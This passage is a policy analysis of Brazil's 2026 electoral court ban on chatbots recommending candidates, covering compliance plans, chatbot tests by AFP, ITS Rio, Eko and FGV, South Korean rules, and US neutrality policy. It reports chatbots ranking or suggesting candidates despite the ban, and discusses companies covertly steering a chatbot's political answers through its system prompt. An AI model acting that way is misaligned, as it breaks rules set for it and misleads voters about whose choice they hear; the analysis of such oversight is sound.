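Brazilian civil society groups had asked for a rule like this. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcome it in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* because chatbots make errors and give private, personalized answers, which makes bias hard for anyone else to spot. They cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians had used chatbots as a source of information. Their concern about private answers is a good one, but it applies much less to @grok, because anyone can read and check its public replies.

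The ban also suits Brazilian law better than American law. Brazil already forbids companies to donate to campaigns or to publish campaign material on their own websites, even for free. A US ban would run into *Citizens United* and the public's right to receive information.

### How the court enforced it

The resolution set no specific penalty for breaking the ban. The election lawyer Diogo Rais told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but The Star reports that the amount isn't fixed in advance and a company could challenge it.

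The court relied on supervision instead. TSE (2026) required online services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to file a compliance plan by 16 August, seven weeks before the first round of voting. Services that offer generative AI had to describe the safeguards that stop their models from recommending a vote, how they handle prompts designed to get around those safeguards, and how often they test them. The court could also order a technical audit. But the test results stay confidential, so voters can't tell how well the safeguards worked.

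A company that filed nothing would get five working days to comply. In the meantime, the court would publicly list it as having failed to file and demand the information directly. The court would also exclude it from the registration that platforms need to sell political promotion, though this would matter little to a company that doesn't sell any.

*Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed documents with Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), and that the plans included ways to avoid voting recommendations. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) is dated 16 August, the day of the deadline. X (2026) filed a plan that covers Grok but names a sister company, SpaceXAI LLC, as responsible for training, updating and running the model.

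Chatbots complied poorly with the ban at first. When AFP tested it a few weeks after it took effect, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all gave opinions on the "best candidates," according to Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box*. ChatGPT named two men as the "technically" best options, though one had already ruled out running for president.

ITS Rio's study seems to show that the ban backfired. The institute tested seven chatbots in March, before the ban, and again in May, using new free accounts and a fresh conversation for each question. The share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78% on average:

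| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase, and Meta's change of model is a more likely cause than the ban. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Each chatbot's score in May was also based on only about eleven questions, so one answer could change it by nine points.

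These percentages also don't measure how often chatbots recommended a candidate. No court had interpreted the ban, so ITS Rio counted any ranking, whatever it was based on. The count could therefore include a chatbot that declined to choose but listed the candidates by their standing in the polls. The ban has the same weakness as the study. If "prioritize" covers the order of a list, any answer that lists candidates breaks the rule, because some name has to come first.

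Chatbots were still suggesting candidates during the election campaign, according to a study by the campaign group Eko that Lopes (2026) covered in August in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*. By early September, federal electoral prosecutors had opened an inquiry into whether AI companies were breaking the rules and had asked the court what it had learned in its meetings with them, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*. The court does not appear to have fined any company over a recommendation.

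In FGV's survey, published two days before the vote, the chatbots avoided openly recommending candidates. The compliance plans may have helped. But FGV, Eko and ITS Rio used different tests, so their results don't establish a trend.

### Rules in South Korea

Brazil's explicit ban is unusual, and ITS Rio describes the country as a pioneer. Since 2024, one of two related rules in South Korea's election law has banned the use of realistic AI-generated images, sound and video for campaigning during the 90 days before an election. That rule targets deepfakes and wouldn't cover a text reply from @grok.

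An older provision, closer in spirit, lets news organizations and civic groups compare candidates' policies and publish the results, but not score or rank the candidates. It was written with human evaluators in mind, but its distinction between comparing and ranking is clearer than Brazil's ban on favoring someone "indirectly." A chatbot could follow the older provision by describing each candidate's position on housing, for example, without saying which is best.

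### Labels, logs, prompts and quiet periods

A label is the easiest alternative to a ban, but readers of @grok already know that its posts are written by AI. They need to know who chose the candidate. A label such as "Grok picked this name from a web search, and SpaceX has endorsed no one" would correct the most likely misunderstanding, and the company would have to find out whether the statement was true before using it.

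A public log of the AI's recommendations would show patterns across replies that can't be seen in any single one. For each public reply that names a candidate, the company could record the race, the question, the candidate, the sources and the model version. Because the replies are already public, the log would affect users' privacy little, particularly if it left out their account names. For private chats, the company could publish totals instead.

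Researchers could use a log to detect a strong lean quickly. If @grok chose the same party 92% of the time, a dozen entries would usually be enough to rule out an even split at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a 55–45 lean would take about 800 entries. Researchers would then have to work out whether the questions explained the pattern, since an account that matches voters to candidates will name more Republicans if more Republicans ask.

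Publishing system prompts would help most with detecting retuning. Grok's new instructions were public in July 2025, and by the day after the change, Lucas Hansen of CivAI had linked them to the rightward shift in its answers, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. But a prompt can't reveal a preference that comes from training. GPT kept choosing Democrats in Convovo's pilot with search turned off, and a published prompt might not explain why. Outsiders also have to trust that the company is using the prompt it published, which an auditor with access to its systems could check.

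A quiet period would stop recommendations just before the vote, when rivals have the least time to answer. Brazil has one for some AI content, which Justice Dias Toffoli calls "technological silence" in TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after, nobody may publish new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or other public figure, even with a label. An ordinary text recommendation probably falls outside that rule, but the general ban covers it all year.

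In the United States, a 72-hour pause before election day would come too late for early voters and would keep the account from helping undecided voters just when they want it. The pause makes more sense for endorsements that the company promotes than for answers to individual voters, because the company can easily announce its endorsements the week before, while voters can't always decide that early.

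### When a government defines neutrality

Rules about political balance give officials power over what AI systems tell voters, and the US government has shown how it might use that power. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality." The order applies only to government purchases, and it makes an exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see. An AI might not breach it by recommending a candidate to a voter who asked. But AI companies want federal contracts, and few would build a model with different political behavior for each customer, so the order could also affect what their models tell the public.

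The companies' other products came under pressure that same month, when Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that an unflattering answer could be consumer fraud. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving consumers.

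The FTC's principle has some merit. If a company advertised @grok as unbiased and secretly told it to recommend A, it would be deceiving its users, and critics of AI endorsements should want someone to stop it. But the word "ideological" leaves officials to decide which answers count. A New Republic opinion piece hostile to the policy points out that the FTC's only example of a company that might be tempted to distort its answers involved Anthropic. The FTC mentioned Grok's maker only once, in a footnote about how companies advertise accuracy, despite the company's record of changing Grok's prompt on political subjects.

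The administration had also cut Anthropic off from federal business after a dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin called its treatment of the company "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," though the two sides later reached an agreement. Companies may win such cases and still decide it's cheaper to give the answers officials prefer. When the "woke AI" order came out, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned that a vague standard encourages companies to do more than the law requires.

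Public perception wouldn't be a better standard. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, raters thought xAI's models were the second most left-leaning of the eight companies' models, although Musk had tried to move Grok to the right. If officials used perception to enforce neutrality, xAI would have to move Grok further right, regardless of how Grok answered questions about a particular race.

The US government has attacked a Brazilian rule with a similar purpose. Diario de Pernambuco's *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos* (2026) describes a February 2024 rule, separate from the chatbot ban, that is meant to stop technology companies from tilting elections through their recommendation algorithms. The US attack suggests that governments' support for neutrality depends partly on who enforces it, although one can consistently oppose that rule and support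 the "woke AI" order, since a purchasing condition is a lighter burden than a general prohibition.

Brazil's ban on recommendations is harder to abuse than a general duty of neutrality, because an AI that says "Vote for A" breaks it whoever A is. Brazil's clause on indirect favoring is easier to abuse, because a prosecutor could find indirect favor in almost any comparison of candidates. A rule against advertising an AI as unbiased while its system prompt names a candidate would leave much less to an official's judgment, since a court would only need to read the advertisement and the prompt.
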